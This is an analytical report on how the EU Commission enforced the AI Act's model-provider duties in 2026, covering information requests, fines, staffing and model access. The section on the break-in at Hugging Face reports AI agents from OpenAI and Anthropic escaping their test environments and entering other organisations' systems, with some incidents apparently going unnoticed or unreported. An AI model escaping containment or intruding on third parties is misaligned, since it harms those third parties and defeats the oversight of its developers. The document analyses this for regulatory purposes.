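The matter could come up again in the Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work together and their combined cost to companies. The Commission opened the review alongside the Omnibus in November 2025 and took comments until 11 March 2026. The amending law does not mention the review or set a date for its conclusions.

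If negotiations moved at the 2026 pace, the Commission would have to propose a further delay to the Annex III rules by late March 2027 for the delay to take effect in time. To postpone the August 2027 deadline for older models, it would have to make a proposal by 25 November 2026. Parliament and the Council could move much faster on a law that changed only a date, as they did twice in 2025.

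## Enforcement of the model duties since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for model providers began to apply, the Commission gained the power to investigate breaches and punish them. Three weeks later it sent companies its first formal questions. By early December it had followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic, but there was no public sign that it had tested a model, ordered a provider to change anything or imposed a fine.

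### Four powers, from questions to fines

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To check whether a provider complies with Articles 53 and 55 | Requests to more than 30 companies in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | None |
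| Order measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation first | None |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | When a provider has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, ignored a request or refused access | None |

The Commission can send an Article 91 request to a provider it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq.

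In an Article 92 evaluation, the AI Office or independent experts it appoints examine the model itself. They can demand access to the model through its programming interface and, if necessary, to its source code. An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the detailed procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page explains that the regulation also covers how the Commission opens proceedings that may end in a fine, and how a provider can see its file and respond to preliminary findings.

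Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, so on paper the harsher measures are easier to impose. In practice, the Commission would struggle to persuade a court that a recall was proportionate if it had never examined the model. A provider can also offer to reduce the risk itself, and the Commission can make that commitment binding.

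The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Lawfare gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. Mondaq applies the full 3% to these companies too. Article 101 supports Mondaq's reading because it lists these failures alongside breaches of the duties, under a single maximum. The lower figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading the authorities about AI systems. Under Lawfare's reading, a company could face a smaller fine for refusing to answer than for the serious breach it was hiding.

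### The first requests

The first requests probably date from 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he is closer to the recipients than Mondaq, which gives 29 August, a Saturday. Virkkunen announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which would explain the later date.

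The number of recipients is also uncertain. On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies in all. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq reports more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen's two figures add up to roughly the Commission's total, so Mondaq probably mistook that total for the number of companies that received copyright questions.

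The Commission did not publish the names. Virkkunen has since confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and how providers monitor a model after release. On security, the Commission asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

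Virkkunen has said that the AI Act requires outside experts to test very capable models, but Article 55 requires up-to-date evaluation without saying that outsiders must do it. The requirement to use outside experts comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. The difference hardly matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the Code's safety chapter. For a company that did not sign, such as Meta, the Commission would have to argue that an evaluation without outside experts no longer counts as up to date. Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent guidance on external evaluation along with its questions, so the Office seems to expect much the same from every company. Meta raised a similar concern when it complained that the Code went beyond the Act.

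The title of the letters, "Simple request for information", could also mislead a recipient. According to Mondaq, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request without penalty when the AI Office investigates AI systems. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate category for simple requests, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks during the first year. The Commission therefore seems to have chosen companies based on whether they had published a summary, rather than how good it was. A provider that published a vague summary in late July, just before fines became possible, would not have received the questions.

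By 9 November the AI Office had received replies and was analysing them. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* quotes Virkkunen as saying all the companies had answered. She was describing the safety questions, so it is less clear whether the companies asked about copyright also replied. The Commission has not published any of the answers.

The Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. The Act sets no deadline for the first version. Until the Commission publishes the list, outsiders cannot check which companies should be answering questions under Article 55, or whether the Commission has missed a model that belongs on it.

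### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. According to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies briefed the Commission, which was in talks with them by 31 July. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

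Incident reporting is the Article 55 duty that most clearly fits the Hugging Face case. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and Virkkunen has said that both companies filed reports, though she did not say how quickly. She also complained that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Article 55 also requires providers to keep track of incidents, so being unaware of one could itself violate the article.

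The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is also relevant because it explicitly covers risks from a model's development. A company that tests how well its agents can hack has good reason to consider whether they might break out of the test environment. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, which can create this danger, but contains no instructions for doing it safely.

The cybersecurity duty is harder to apply, because protecting a model most naturally means keeping intruders out and preventing theft. At Hugging Face, the danger came from OpenAI's own agents and threatened a third party. The Commission's August questions suggest that it reads the duty more broadly and also expects providers to contain their models.

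All of this assumes that the duties apply to a model under test, despite the exemption in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption clearly covers these incidents and that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. His comments appeared in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes them.

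An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Little in the Act's wording supports the comparison, although it is intuitive. The model rules apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and a company does not do that by losing control of a model. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

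The official's position is also narrower than the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, in which the Commission expected providers to assess risks from the start of pre-training. If the Commission won't enforce anything during testing, it can't act against a company with badly secured tests until something gets out. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Such a power would be hard to reconcile with either the exemption or the official's promise.

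The Commission has better arguments. One is that Article 55's reference to development would mean much less if the law covered nothing before release, although OpenAI could reply that a provider can assess the risks from development once the model is on sale. Another depends on which models were involved. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the EU market by mid-July, the exemption would not cover further tests of it. The same might be true of an unreleased version from the same pre-training run, because the Commission treats such versions as one model.

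It could also avoid the dispute by focusing on models that are clearly on the market. If a company uses the same test environments and security staff for released and unreleased models, a weakness found through an unreleased model may also put the company in breach of its duties for the released ones.

Timing also complicates any fine, because the duties applied in July 2026 but Article 101, which provides for fines, did not. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before the penalty existed. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued into August, such as an incident still unreported or a test environment still unrepaired.

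So far the AI Office has only asked questions. Bot Mutiny, summarising Euronews, reports that the office sent requests about the incidents after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's account in November suggests that the requests came in two stages. In August the AI Office asked the leading companies about their general practices, and on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

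If that is right, the formal questions about Hugging Face came almost four months after the break-in and three months after the Commission could first have sent them. Informal contact with the companies may have made the delay less serious, but the questions were basic, which suggests that these talks had left large gaps in what the Commission knew. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), but she did not say that it would.

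The Commission sent its next requests about AI on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on the day the new ban on such systems took effect. It sent those requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act's model duties.

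### Staff, experts and access to models

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The two figures probably count mostly the same people. A year earlier Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers had asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole office.

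With about ten companies on the safety list, 36 people is fewer than four per company. They have to read the answers, follow up on incidents, review the risk reports that signatories submit under the Code, and consider any objections from providers to their models' classification. This is probably enough people to send questions and read the replies, but evaluating several frontier models at once would be much harder.

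The AI Office has also lacked access to the models. By May 2026 it had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but had not gained access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. By June Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

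Since August the Commission has not had to wait for such offers, because it can fine a provider that refuses access for an Article 92 evaluation. But it also needs a secure place to run a model that might escape. In September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it will probably have to rely on outside experts or on the provider's own systems. The provider's systems would be an awkward choice if the Commission wanted to check their security.

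The Scientific Panel provides some help. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts on 1 June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On the same day, it appointed the Advisory Forum, whose absence civil society groups had criticised in July 2025. The panel's members, most of them academics, serve in a personal capacity for two years, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. They can advise on how to test a model, and their formal alerts can lead to an evaluation. But they have other jobs, so they cannot replace permanent staff.

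The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts warned that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. There is no public indication that the panel issued a formal alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* notes that the panel first met in person on 23 November.

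The AI Office can also learn about breaches through a secure channel it has opened for whistleblowers who work with providers and another for companies that build on providers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A software firm whose CV sorter runs on another company's language model could use the second channel to complain that the model's developer was withholding technical information. Anyone can use the general complaint tool, but it is for AI systems rather than models. A newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its articles therefore has no dedicated channel, although it could still write to the AI Office.

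In November, before a meeting of EU leaders on AI, Finland and Estonia called for an EU plan for serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary had separately proposed a team of evaluators with security clearance. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) had already described criticism within the EU that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. Risto Uuk had opposed the 2025 pause, but here he was summarising other people's complaints.

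### Did developers keep their models out of the EU?

In 2025 Hugo Weber of Mirakl worried that American developers might withhold their latest models from Europe to avoid its rules. Sixteen months after the duties began to apply, there is little public evidence that they have done so.

OpenAI released GPT-5 within a week of the start date, and put GPT-5.2 on the EU market on its launch day. The training summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral suggest that they also placed models on the EU market, because a provider owes a summary only for a model it places there.

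European authorities could not test Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Anthropic had limited the model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies worldwide, so most American businesses could not use it either. The Decoder does not link the restriction to the AI Act.

Some companies held back AI products in the EU before the model duties applied, but they mainly blamed other laws. In June 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features, citing the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large technology platforms. The following month Meta withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model, mostly because of uncertainty about data protection law. A two-year pause of the AI Act's model duties would not have removed either obstacle.

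The duties may still have caused delays. A company can release a model in Europe a few weeks late without giving a reason, and a small developer may decide to avoid the EU without telling anyone. Companies also had little to fear from the Commission before August 2026, so their behaviour up to then is weak evidence of what they would do under strict enforcement. An expensive evaluation or a large fine could lead a developer to launch elsewhere first.

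The Commission would consider some delays acceptable. In October Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If a provider assesses a model under Article 55, finds a serious risk and takes another two months to reduce it, the duty has worked as intended. Two months spent waiting for an unclear answer from the AI Office would be much closer to what the campaign warned about. Outsiders may be unable to tell these delays apart, because Article 55 does not require providers to publish their reasons for a delay.
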